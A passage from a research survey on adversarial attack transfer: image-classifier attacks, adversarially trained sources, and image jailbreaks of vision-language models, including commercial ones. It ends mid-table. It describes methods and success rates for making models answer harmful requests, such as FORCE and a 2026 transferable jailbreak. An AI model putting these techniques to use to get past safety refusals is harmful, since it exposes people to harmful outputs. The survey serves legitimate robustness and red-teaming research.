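Xie and colleagues suggested that the resized attacks fool models throughout a small region around the image and so have a better chance of fooling a different model. They left this hypothesis for later work and did not measure how often the images survived alterations on their source models. They tested the attacks on three leading defenses from a 2017 competition. Success rose from 35.6% to 58.4% on a defense that randomly resizes images, from 30.9% to 48.0% on one that combines JPEG compression, rotation,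 shifting and zooming, and from 14.0% to 22.7% on one that removes noise with a neural network. Because each defended system has its own classifier, these rates reflect both surviving the alteration and transferring to that classifier.

The same experiments also tested momentum, in which the attack keeps a running average of its past gradients and steps in that direction. No part of this procedure is designed to make the image survive changes. For images transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, momentum raised the success rate from 14.8% to 36.6%, slightly more than random resizing did. Combining the two raised it to 63.9%. Improving the search can evidently increase transfer about as much as a method designed to produce robustness.

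Random resizing also changes the search, because it alters the gradient at every step. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a more robust final image from the effect of a different search. Momentum may also make images more robust, since adding momentum alone raised success against the resizing defense from 35.6% to 45.7%. Separating the effects of robustness and search would require survival rates on the source model for all four versions of the attack.

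### Flatness across nine attacks

Qiu and colleagues compared nine attack methods instead of changing one. They attacked 100 photographs on each of two source models, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and averaged transfer over several target models. To measure flatness, they sampled 100 random points near each attacked image and calculated both the standard deviation of the loss over these points and the slope, which is the average change in loss per unit of distance from the attacked image.

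Flatter methods generally transferred better. The paper reports rank correlations between transfer and standard deviation of −0.92 for ResNet-50 and −1 for Inception-v3, but ranking its published values gives −0.88 and −0.95. For slope, the correlations are −0.90 and −0.87. (A value of −1 would mean that the order by flatness and the order by transfer match perfectly.)

These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from nine averages, and the methods differ in more than flatness. In the paper's comparisons, the three methods with the worst transfer used 10 gradient computations per image, while the other six used between 200 and 3,100. More computation could improve both flatness and transfer.

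Individual methods also don't fit the pattern. On ResNet-50, the slope for EMI was nearly six times as steep as the slope for RAP (0.369 and 0.065), yet their transfer rates were almost the same (79.1% and 79.6%). The gradient penalty of Ge and colleagues had a slope of 0.100, steeper than RAP's, but transferred better, at 89.4%.

All nine methods fooled the source models on every image, so failures on those models don't explain the differences. The study reports only averages for each method, so it provides little evidence about the co-occurrence claim, which concerns individual attacks. The researchers also didn't measure how well the attacks survived realistic changes such as compression.

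### Resizing with an adversarially trained source

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, kept the attack the same and varied the source model. They used two ResNet-50 classifiers, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They ran iterative attacks with momentum on each classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without a random resize at every step. Their resize shrinks the image by up to about a tenth and pads it back to its original size at a random position. The success rates below cover all 1,000 images, including any that the target model would have misclassified without an attack.

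| Target model | Standard source, no resizing | Standard source, resizing | Adversarially trained source, no resizing | Adversarially trained source, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

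Resizing improved transfer to all four target models from the standard source but reduced it from the adversarially trained source. The effect also held when Jiang and Chen counted only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Even with resizing, images from the adversarially trained source still transferred better than those from the standard source, for reasons discussed in the next section.

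A ceiling effect could explain a smaller gain, since an attack that already succeeds 76% of the time has less room to improve, but it would not explain a loss. A second experiment makes a ceiling effect even less plausible. Jiang and Chen took six ResNet-50 models that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, measured by the largest pixel change used in training, and attacked Swin-B with 500 images from each.

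| Largest pixel change in training (of 255 levels) | Transfer without resizing | Transfer with resizing | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

The first and last models had similar transfer rates before resizing, 41.2% and 44.4%, but resizing had opposite effects on them. Against a second target, ViT-B, the effect was close to zero for the two weakest levels of adversarial training and clearly negative from level 2 upward, so the exact level at which resizing starts to reduce transfer is uncertain.

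Jiang and Chen also added resizing to ten published attack methods. Against Swin-B, resizing reduced transfer from the adversarially trained source for all ten and improved transfer from the standard source for nine, though many of these changes were small. Because the methods are similar and use the same images, Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten results provide about as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

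These results show that optimizing an attack to survive a change does not reliably improve its transfer. They don't show whether the attacks that transferred worse were more robust, because the main experiments measured success on target models, not survival on the source model. Optimizing for resizing may have made the attacks from the adversarially trained source more robust but less transferable, which would contradict the causal claim in that setting. Or those attacks may have already tolerated resizing well, in which case optimizing for it distorted them without making them more robust. Testing survival on the source model would distinguish these explanations.

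### The bias-variance account

Jiang and Chen's explanation is that computing gradients on resized images has two effects. As in the smoothing argument, averaging cancels random fluctuations, which lowers the gradient's variance. But resizing also blurs fine detail and turns the gradient away from its original direction, which introduces a bias. Standard models have noisy gradients, so they should gain more from the lower variance than they lose from the bias. Adversarially trained models usually have smooth gradients, so there is little noise to cancel and the bias remains.

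They formalize this by treating the gradient as a signal, shared with the target model, plus random noise. Let ρ be the ratio of the signal's squared length to the noise's expected squared length. Without resizing, a measure of how well the gradient aligns with the signal is

√(ρ / (1 + ρ))

and with averaging over resized images it becomes

c / √(1 + k/ρ)

Here c, which is below 1, measures how well resizing preserves the direction of the signal, and k measures the noise that remains after averaging. Jiang and Chen estimated ρ at 1.0 for the standard ResNet-50 and 37.3 for the adversarially trained one. With invented values of 0.9 for c and 0.05 for k, resizing raises the alignment of the standard model's gradient from 0.71 to 0.88 but lowers that of the adversarially trained model from 0.99 to 0.90. At these values of c and k, resizing improves alignment only when ρ is below 4.

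Direct measurements partly support the account. Jiang and Chen averaged gradients over 20 resized copies of each image and compared the variance of the average with that of a single ordinary gradient. The variance fell for all six standard models, to about 6% of its original value for ResNet-50. It rose for eight of nine adversarially trained models, because random resizing added more variation than the gradient had to begin with. The gradient's direction and size changed by similar amounts in both groups. Jiang and Chen also tested resizing and shifting the image's position separately. For adversarially trained sources, resizing reduced transfer by 9.7 percentage points and shifting reduced it by 2.3, which fits the idea that blurring causes most of the harm.

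The ninth adversarially trained model, the ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training in the table above, does not fit the account. Its gradients are as noisy as a standard model's, and averaging cut their variance to about 3%, so resizing should have helped, but it lowered transfer by 6.6 points. The mathematical model also treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, which the measurements contradict. A threshold derived from a variant of that mathematical model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for only two of seven new source models.

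A simpler test did better on ImageNet. Jiang and Chen measured how much a source model's gradient changes when the image changes very slightly, and made their predictions before running the attacks. They correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven new models, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the test was right 21 times, no more often than a rule based only on whether the source model had adversarial training. Jiang and Chen present the bias-variance account as a candidate explanation, which seems appropriately cautious.

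The effect is also much weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, with resizing at half of the steps, transfer rose by 2 to 4 percentage points for four standard sources and fell by about 4 for two adversarially trained sources. In a larger test with much more severe and more frequent resizing, transfer fell for all 13 sources, including the four standard ones. Requiring too much robustness to resizing can therefore hurt transfer from standard models as well.

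On CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 categories, the effect nearly disappeared. At the usual amount of resizing, transfer changed by −0.1 to +1.5 points across seven source models, and adversarially trained sources did not lose transfer on average. Small images may leave less room for the blurring that resizing causes, but the choice of targets could explain the result just as well. All the CIFAR-100 targets were adversarially trained, while most targets in the other experiments were not. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained source lost 6.8 points against a standard target and gained 0.1 against an adversarially trained one.

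## Experiments that attack better-defended image models

In Jiang and Chen's experiments, attack images made on an adversarially trained classifier usually transferred better than those made on a standard one, and the advantage was largest when the adversarial training was mild. Other teams have studied this effect directly, but they vary the robustness of the source model, not of the attack, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether robust attacks transfer.

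### A little robustness

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reported an early version of the finding. Mild adversarial training of the source model slightly improved transfer when any wrong answer counted as success, and improved it much more when the attacker wanted one particular wrong category.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* tested the harder version of the attack, in which the target model must choose a category picked by the attacker, using several ResNet-50 source models. These models differed in ε, the largest change that attacks could make to an image during training, measured as a distance across all its pixels. The researchers used each source model to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and counted how often a target model chose the attacker's category.

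| Target model | Standard source | Mild training (ε = 0.1) | Stronger training (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Transfer to the first three targets, which are convolutional networks like the source, peaked near ε = 0.1. With stronger training, transfer to DenseNet-121 fell below the rate from the standard source. Transfer to ViT and CLIP, which are transformers, peaked at a higher ε. The best ε also depends on the loss the attack optimizes. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, transfer to VGG-16 was higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.1 (69.3% against 59.4%).

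The researchers suspected that slightly robust models share more features with other models. To test this, they altered one photograph until the source model's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a second photograph, then checked whether a target model's internal responses to the altered photograph and the second one also matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average for the target Xception was 0.46 with a standard source, 0.59 with a source trained at ε = 0.1, and 0.40 with one trained at ε = 5. They attribute the decline to the strongly trained model not using many fragile features that standard models still use, so an attack on it does not alter those features.

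If so, the best source model should depend on the target model, and it did. Attacks from standard sources did not transfer to targets with strong adversarial training (ε = 3), but attacks on these targets succeeded substantially more often as the source became more robust.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the same rise and fall to the trade-off between the source model's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target. The paper measures smoothness by σ, the sharpest curvature of the loss at an ordinary image, averaged over many images. A lower σ means a smoother model. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

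Adversarial training smooths a model because it penalizes the largest rise in loss that an attack of size ε can cause. At an image where the loss is at a minimum, the slope is zero and this rise is approximately

½ σ ε²

Training therefore pushes σ down, more strongly at larger ε. In the paper's measurements, σ fell steeply at small ε and then leveled off, while gradient similarity to standard targets kept falling. The researchers attribute the loss of similarity to the training data, because attacked images follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, and models trained on different distributions end up with different gradients.

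To test the trade-off further, they trained source models in several other ways and ran regressions for 24 combinations of target model and attack limit. Smoothness and gradient similarity together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, but neither is enough alone. For example, label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly uncertain labels, made models smoother but their gradients less similar, and transfer from CIFAR-10 models to a ResNet-50 fell from 79.9% to 47.5% at an attack limit of 8 levels.

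How strongly similarity and smoothness correlate with transfer also depends on the size of the attack. For the same ResNet-50 target, raising the limit from 4 to 16 levels lowered the correlation between similarity and transfer from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the correlation between smoothness and transfer from 0.54 to 0.75. This makes sense because the similarity measure compares gradients at the original image. The initial direction matters most for a small attack, which stays close to that image, but it remains useful for a larger attack only if the gradient changes slowly.

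Tests on three commercial image-recognition services fit this pattern. The table shows how often images made on each source caused any wrong answer.

| Service and attack limit | Standard source | Mild training (ε = 1) | Strong training (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 8 levels | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Baidu, 8 levels | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Alibaba, 8 levels | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Amazon, 16 levels | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
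| Baidu, 16 levels | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba, 16 levels | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

Mild training helped in every row, though barely in the first. Strong training hurt transfer on all three services at 8 levels, but helped on two of them at 16.

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) provide independent evidence for the same two factors. They saved copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers throughout training and found that attacks on partly trained copies transferred better than attacks on finished ones. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and source architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Stopping early gave no benefit in models with effective adversarial training, perhaps because that training already keeps curvature low.

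### "Defense That Attacks"

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran the largest matched comparison of standard and adversarially trained source models in *Defense That Attacks*. They assembled both versions of 36 architectures. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken 5,184 source-target pairs, so they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and of eight larger ones as targets, which gave 128 pairs. They used each source to attack 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a momentum-based method that could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

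The paper reports the targets' average accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means better transfer. But the adversarially trained targets were less accurate even without an attack, so the table also shows accuracy on the unaltered photographs and how much the attack reduced it. "Trained" means adversarially trained.

| Source → target | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
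|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained → trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Trained → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard → trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer best between two adversarially trained models. This holds when transfer is measured by raw accuracy or by the share of accuracy lost. But when it is measured in percentage points of accuracy lost, attacks built on adversarially trained models work equally well against targets with and without adversarial training.

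Comparing the two sources on the same targets avoids the problem, because each target's initial accuracy is the same for both sources. Switching from a standard to a trained source lowered the accuracy of trained targets by a further 34.9 points and that of standard targets by only 6.3. The trained source lowered accuracy more in all 32 comparisons on trained targets and in 27 of 32 on standard targets. Three of the five exceptions pair a source and target from the same architecture family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. The other two are DenseNet-121 against EfficientNet-B7, and EfficientNet-B0 against a version of MobileNet that uses parts of EfficientNet's design.

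The source models in this comparison may differ in more than adversarial training, because Awad and colleagues did the adversarial training themselves but downloaded the standard models. Other training differences could affect the results, since *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that some common ways of altering training images, such as blending two photographs, reduce transfer considerably. Training a standard model with otherwise the same settings as the adversarially trained one would rule out this explanation.

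The 16-level attack limit was also eight times the 2 levels used in adversarial training. A direct attack of only 5 levels cut the accuracy of the eight trained targets to between 6% and 13%. At 16 levels, these models had little protection left, so a transferred attack had much less to overcome than "robust" implies.

At such a high limit, an attack may also succeed by degrading the picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this can be mistaken for transfer in tests that allow changes of 16 levels and accept any wrong answer. They prefer a limit of 4. General degradation can't explain most of the result here, because attacks from standard sources had the same limit and lowered the trained targets' scores by only 16 points. But attacks from trained sources may do a different kind of damage. Awad and colleagues mapped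 which pixels influenced a DenseNet-121's answer for a photograph of an ostrich. The trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that obscures the head and legs could make many models answer wrongly without exploiting any peculiarity they share. Repeating the 128 tests at 4 levels would help to show whether the attacks work by obscuring such features or by exploiting a shared peculiarity.

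### A study with the opposite result

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attacks across 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They used lower limits of 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Their defended models come from RobustBench, a public benchmark and collection of robust classifiers. They report each target's total error rate under attack, which includes its mistakes on unaltered images. Subtracting those mistakes makes the results comparable with those of Awad and colleagues, shown in the first column below. The other columns average all nine attacks and use a defended source of median robustness.

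| Source → target | Points lost, ImageNet, 16 levels | Points lost, ImageNet, 4 levels | Points lost, CIFAR-10, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
| Defended → standard | 51.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
| Standard → defended | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Defended → defended | 51.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

In both studies, a defended source was better for attacking a defended target. Against standard targets, a defended source was slightly better in the first study and far worse in the second. This difference remains after converting both sets of results to points lost, so it does not come from the choice of measure.

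The attack limit probably explains much of the difference in results. On ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that replacing a standard source model with an adversarially trained one raised transfer to VGG-16 by 3.5 points at a limit of 4 levels (from 11.2% to 14.7%) and by 34.8 points at a limit of 16 (from 61.7% to 96.5%).

The strength of the training also differs. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of up to 2 levels. RobustBench favors stronger training because it ranks models by their accuracy under attacks of 4 or 8 levels, and strong training tends to reduce transfer to standard models. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and Chen still found that attacks transferred better from a ResNet-50 trained at 4 levels than from a standard one.

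On CIFAR-10, the standard models may also be unusually similar to each other. Fenaux and colleagues took them all from one code repository, whereas the defended models come from many research groups. Similar training could give standard sources an advantage on standard targets, much as a shared architecture did in three of the five exceptions above.

The choice of attack matters less, since standard sources did better on standard targets with nearly every method. LGV was a partial exception, lowering the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 targets by 89.5 points even with the most robust source. LGV continues to train the source model before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this extra training removes much of the source's robustness.

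They also tested whether, among defended models, more robust sources produce more transferable attacks. They ranked their defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong direct attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack all the other defended models. Across the nine attack methods, the correlation between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They concluded that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

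Ten models can't support a conclusion that strong. A correlation across ten models must exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship. The models also differ in architecture and training method, which could hide the effect of robustness. And because none of them is a standard model, the experiment can't detect the initial rise that "little robustness" refers to. Its result is compatible with the large difference that the same study found between standard and defended sources.

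### Does it help to keep a defense secret?

Fenaux and colleagues use these results to ask whether developers should reveal that a model has a defense, since an attacker who knows about the defense can choose a matching source. They model this as a game in which the defender chooses a standard or defended target, the attacker chooses a standard or defended source, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. They compare a version in which both choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first.

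For the attack VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are as follows.

| | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard source | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended source | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender's choice of model is public, the defended model is the best option, with a worst-case error rate of 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random and using the standard model 21.5% of the time. The attacker then gets an average error rate of 36.07% from either source, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than when the choice is public.

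Across nine attacks and two datasets, the public choice was worse for the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. If the attacker can also pick the best of the nine attacks, the difference is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security.

The numbers barely support that conclusion. Replacing the median defended source with the least robust one lowers the 36.41% in the table to 34.35%, a change six times as large as the benefit of secrecy. The benefit also depends on the defender using an undefended model about a fifth of the time. In this game, a company that always defends its model gains nothing by hiding this from an attacker who already expects it.

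The study also shows that researchers who test defended models only with attacks from standard source models can badly underestimate the danger. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from a standard source model added 4.6 points of error, compared with 17.2 for the best attack from a defended one.

### Robust sources and robust attacks

The transfer rates in this section don't show whether an attack made on a robust model is itself robust, because the researchers did not check whether the finished images still fooled that model after compression, cropping or added noise.

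In theory, using a more robust source model could make an attack either more or less likely to survive alterations to the image. A smoother source's loss changes more slowly around the attacked image, which should help the attack survive. But a robust source is also harder to fool, so the attack may only just succeed. In the toy model above, survival depends on the attack's margin divided by its sensitivity to noise, so if adversarial training halved both, the survival rate would stay the same.

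Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring attack robustness, although they describe their result as transfer. They studied purification, a perturbation defense that filters, compresses or regenerates an image to try to remove an attack before classification. Attacks made against one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against others, at a limit of 4 levels. Every purifier was paired with the same classifier, so these attacks survived many different alterations on a single model. The result is a serious reason not to rely on keeping a purifier secret, but it doesn't show that the attacks would fool a different classifier.

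### Publishing a robust model and deploying one

Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could produce a population of models that are especially useful for attacking others. An attacker can use a model as a source in these experiments only with access to its parameters, which a company that runs a robust model privately does not provide. Publishing the model does provide it, but attackers already have alternatives. Fenaux and colleagues gathered 92 defended models from RobustBench, and one more would add much only if it resembled valuable targets more closely than the existing ones do. (Attacks on well-defended language models raise a similar issue, which the section on red-teaming competitions takes up.)

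Deploying adversarial training widely matters mainly because it changes the target models. With perturbations of 4 levels on ImageNet, the most effective combination of attack and source produced an average error rate of 36.5% on adversarially trained targets and 71.1% on standard ones, so adversarial training protected models even when the attacker chose the best source. With perturbations of 16 levels and adversarially trained sources, adversarially trained targets did worse than standard ones, with 13.2% accuracy compared with 26.6%. Whether widespread adversarial training makes models safer overall therefore depends partly on how visible an attacker's changes can be.

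The remaining concern is that the same image might fool many defended models. Average accuracies can't settle this, because two models that each get half of the attacked images wrong could fail on the same half or on opposite halves. A single image would fool both only in the first case. Measuring this requires every target's result on each image.

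## Image jailbreaks of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the connector that converts those numbers into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model itself, which processes the converted image along with the user's text. In an image jailbreak, the attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the model answers a request that it would refuse with an ordinary image.

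Image jailbreaks attack a vision-language model through pixels, so noise, gradients and flatness mean the same as in the experiments on image classifiers. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, as with a text jailbreak. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and some text jailbreaks transfer between chatbots, so there was good reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer too.

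### A large search that found almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation on more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few vision encoders and language models in many ways. Each attack image had to work for many different requests. The researchers used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how harmful the answers were and how useful they were to a wrongdoer, and compared these ratings with those for the same image before optimization.

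Researchers optimized images to jailbreak 30 vision-language models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke its source model within 500 optimization steps, but the researchers found no transfer to any other model, even when source and target shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimizing an image against several models at once did not help it transfer to others: in each of three groups of eight models, a single image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

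Transfer appeared only between closely related models. Four of the models started from identical parameters and differed only in how much extra data they trained on. An image made on the first raised the ratings of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. These figures are ratings of the answers, not shares of successful attempts. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the rating under attack was about 40%, not far above the 30% the model got without an attack. When the researchers used eight close relatives of each target as sources, ratings on most targets came near the maximum.

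One closely related model resisted even that. It was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together, while the source model's training had only the second stage. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token suffixes (a token is a word or piece of a word) has roughly 100 digits, while the number of possible 512 × 512 color images has about 1.9 million. A search through that many images can easily find one that works on the source model and no other. This would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one. But it can't be the full explanation, because adversarial images for classifiers transfer despite comparable freedom. If an image has 268,203 pixel values and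 each may change by up to 16 levels in either direction, the number of possible versions still has about 400,000 digits.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) found the same lack of transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text in one shared format instead of using a separate connector. By contrast, Zhenxing Niu and colleagues (2024) claimed transfer to several open models, but they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the paper's example of "strong model-transferability" on the same target model without an image, they got almost the same answer. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) also report transfer to unseen architectures in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They optimized an image on several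 models at once, so their finding conflicts more directly with the result for groups of eight.

### Measuring sharpness

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the shape of the attacker's loss. They made jailbreak images on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, changing each pixel by at most 32 of 255 levels, and measured the loss's sharpness in two ways. In both, a low loss means a successful attack.

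For the first measurement, they moved the finished image in two directions, the one in which the loss rises fastest and a random one, and recalculated the loss at each point. The loss was nearly 0 at the unmoved image. Moving the image by 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels, in the direction of fastest rise increased the loss to above 0.28, and the attack failed. For the second, they kept the image fixed and shifted the model's parameters. A shift of 0.0002 could make the attack fail.

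The parameter test is meant to imitate transfer, since a target model is in some sense the source model with different parameters. This is reasonable for closely related models, and it fits the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which transfer weakened with further training. The test is less informative about separately trained models, whose parameters do not correspond one to one.

The pixel test comes closer to measuring attack robustness, but random noise rarely changes the image in the direction that would weaken the attack most, so a sharp attack could still survive it. In other measurements from the paper, the attack depended heavily on fine detail late in the optimization, and removing the third-highest of ten frequency bands was enough to defeat it. Blurring and compression also remove fine detail, so they would probably defeat it too.

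Lin and colleagues then built FORCE, an attack designed to find flatter regions and rely less on fine detail. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each target answered when the attacker could try up to 100 images per request. The middle column shows results for random resizing, the method of Xie and colleagues from the section on more robust adversarial images.

| Target model | Ordinary attack | With random resizing | FORCE |
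|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 61 | 65 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | – | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | – | 2 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 70% on commercial models across its three sets of requests. In this set, the gain was one more answer from Claude, one more from GPT-5 and no more from Gemini. On the five open models, FORCE raised the average from 40.8 to 47.6. Random resizing alone, which is designed to make images tolerate resizing, produced most of that gain, raising the average to 46.0.

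The high rates on the first three models need a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.6, without any attack, complied with 80% of the requests in the public test set SafeBench and 21% of those in another, AdvBench. Allowing a hundred tries per request inflates the rates further. With one image per request, the ordinary attack and FORCE each succeeded on LLaVA-v1.6 26% of the time.

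Lin and colleagues also added random noise to FORCE images before testing them on Idefics3. Success was 64% without noise, between 64% and 68% with moderate noise, and 62% to 63% with noise of up to 32 levels. This shows that noise is a poor defense against an attacker with many images, but we can't conclude that flatter attacks are more robust, because the test had no ordinary attack for comparison and ran on a target model. With up to 100 images per request, many images could also fail without much effect on the overall success rate.

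### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, from October 2025, offers a different explanation. It distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, the numbers it computes from the input. Two models can respond to inputs in the same way but use quite different internal numbers, so a change to those numbers that affects one model's output may not affect the other's.

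The paper proves this for a simple pair of networks. The first computes representations φ(x) from an input x and combines them with weights w, so its output is w · φ(x). The second uses representations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, and both networks give the same output for every input. Any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the representations, the first output changes by

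w · δ

and the second by

w · (Qδ)

These are equal only if Q leaves the effect of δ unchanged. Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the strongest attack of its size on the first network. The ratio of δ's effect on the second network to its effect on the first then averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, the typical size is 1.2%, and by the paper's bound, the chance that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth as large as on the first, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

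The proof doesn't show which kind of attack an image jailbreak is. A picture is an input, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of pictures and text, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly by the same argument. The explanation also requires that each connector translate pictures in its own way, so that a picture reaches the language model as something like a change to its internal representations.

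To test the general distinction, the researchers first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred with similar or slightly lower success, while attacks on internal layers transferred much less. In language models, they optimized a series of 80 internal vectors in place of words. These jailbroke the source model, though unreliably, and were overwhelmingly ineffective on separately developed models. But they transferred among 13 variants of one Llama model, whose representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models.

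They then turned to the Prismatic suite. Text suffixes made on two of its models had success rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14, so these models are not generally resistant to transfer. No two models the researchers could compare had similar representations of the same pictures just after the connector. When the researchers skipped the vision encoder and connector and optimized the numbers that the language model receives, the attacks transferred, though nobody can upload such an attack as a picture. The transfer supports the idea that the connector is the obstacle, and it fits the result for the close relative whose connector had a separate training stage.

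Two findings complicate this account. First, jailbreak images didn't transfer between Chameleon models either, even though these models have no separate connector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but it did not test them. Second, some attack images do transfer between vision-language models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) altered pictures so that models recognized something else in them. In one comparison, this worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o, 76% on Gemini 2.0 and 17% on Claude 3.5. Different connectors evidently preserve much of what a picture depicts, so an image jailbreak might transfer if it relied on recognizable content instead of one connector's peculiarities.

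If this account is right, flatness can improve transfer only to a limited extent, because a flatter attack doesn't reduce the differences between models (the term D in the 2025 bound).

### The 2026 results

In February 2026, Cui and colleagues reported much better transfer from a single source model, Qwen2-VL-7B. One image, used with modified request text, raised the average success rate across five other open models from 40.6% to 71.1% on SafeBench and from 6.0% to 52.2% on AdvBench. The gains on commercial models were smaller. Success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so each gain is only five to seven more answers. The researchers had also left out the most harmful requests.

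Their attack combines two main elements. The first is an objective that rewards a range of suitable answers instead of one exact wording, which smooths the loss surface. The second is a set of constraints that favor image patterns able to survive movement, rotation and resizing. The researchers also tested each element alone. The averages below cover four open target models.

| Version | Source model, SafeBench | Targets, SafeBench | Targets, AdvBench |
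|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4% | 40.9% | 6.3% |
| Modified text, no attack image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| Smoother objective only | 89.8% | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Image constraints only | 72.4% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
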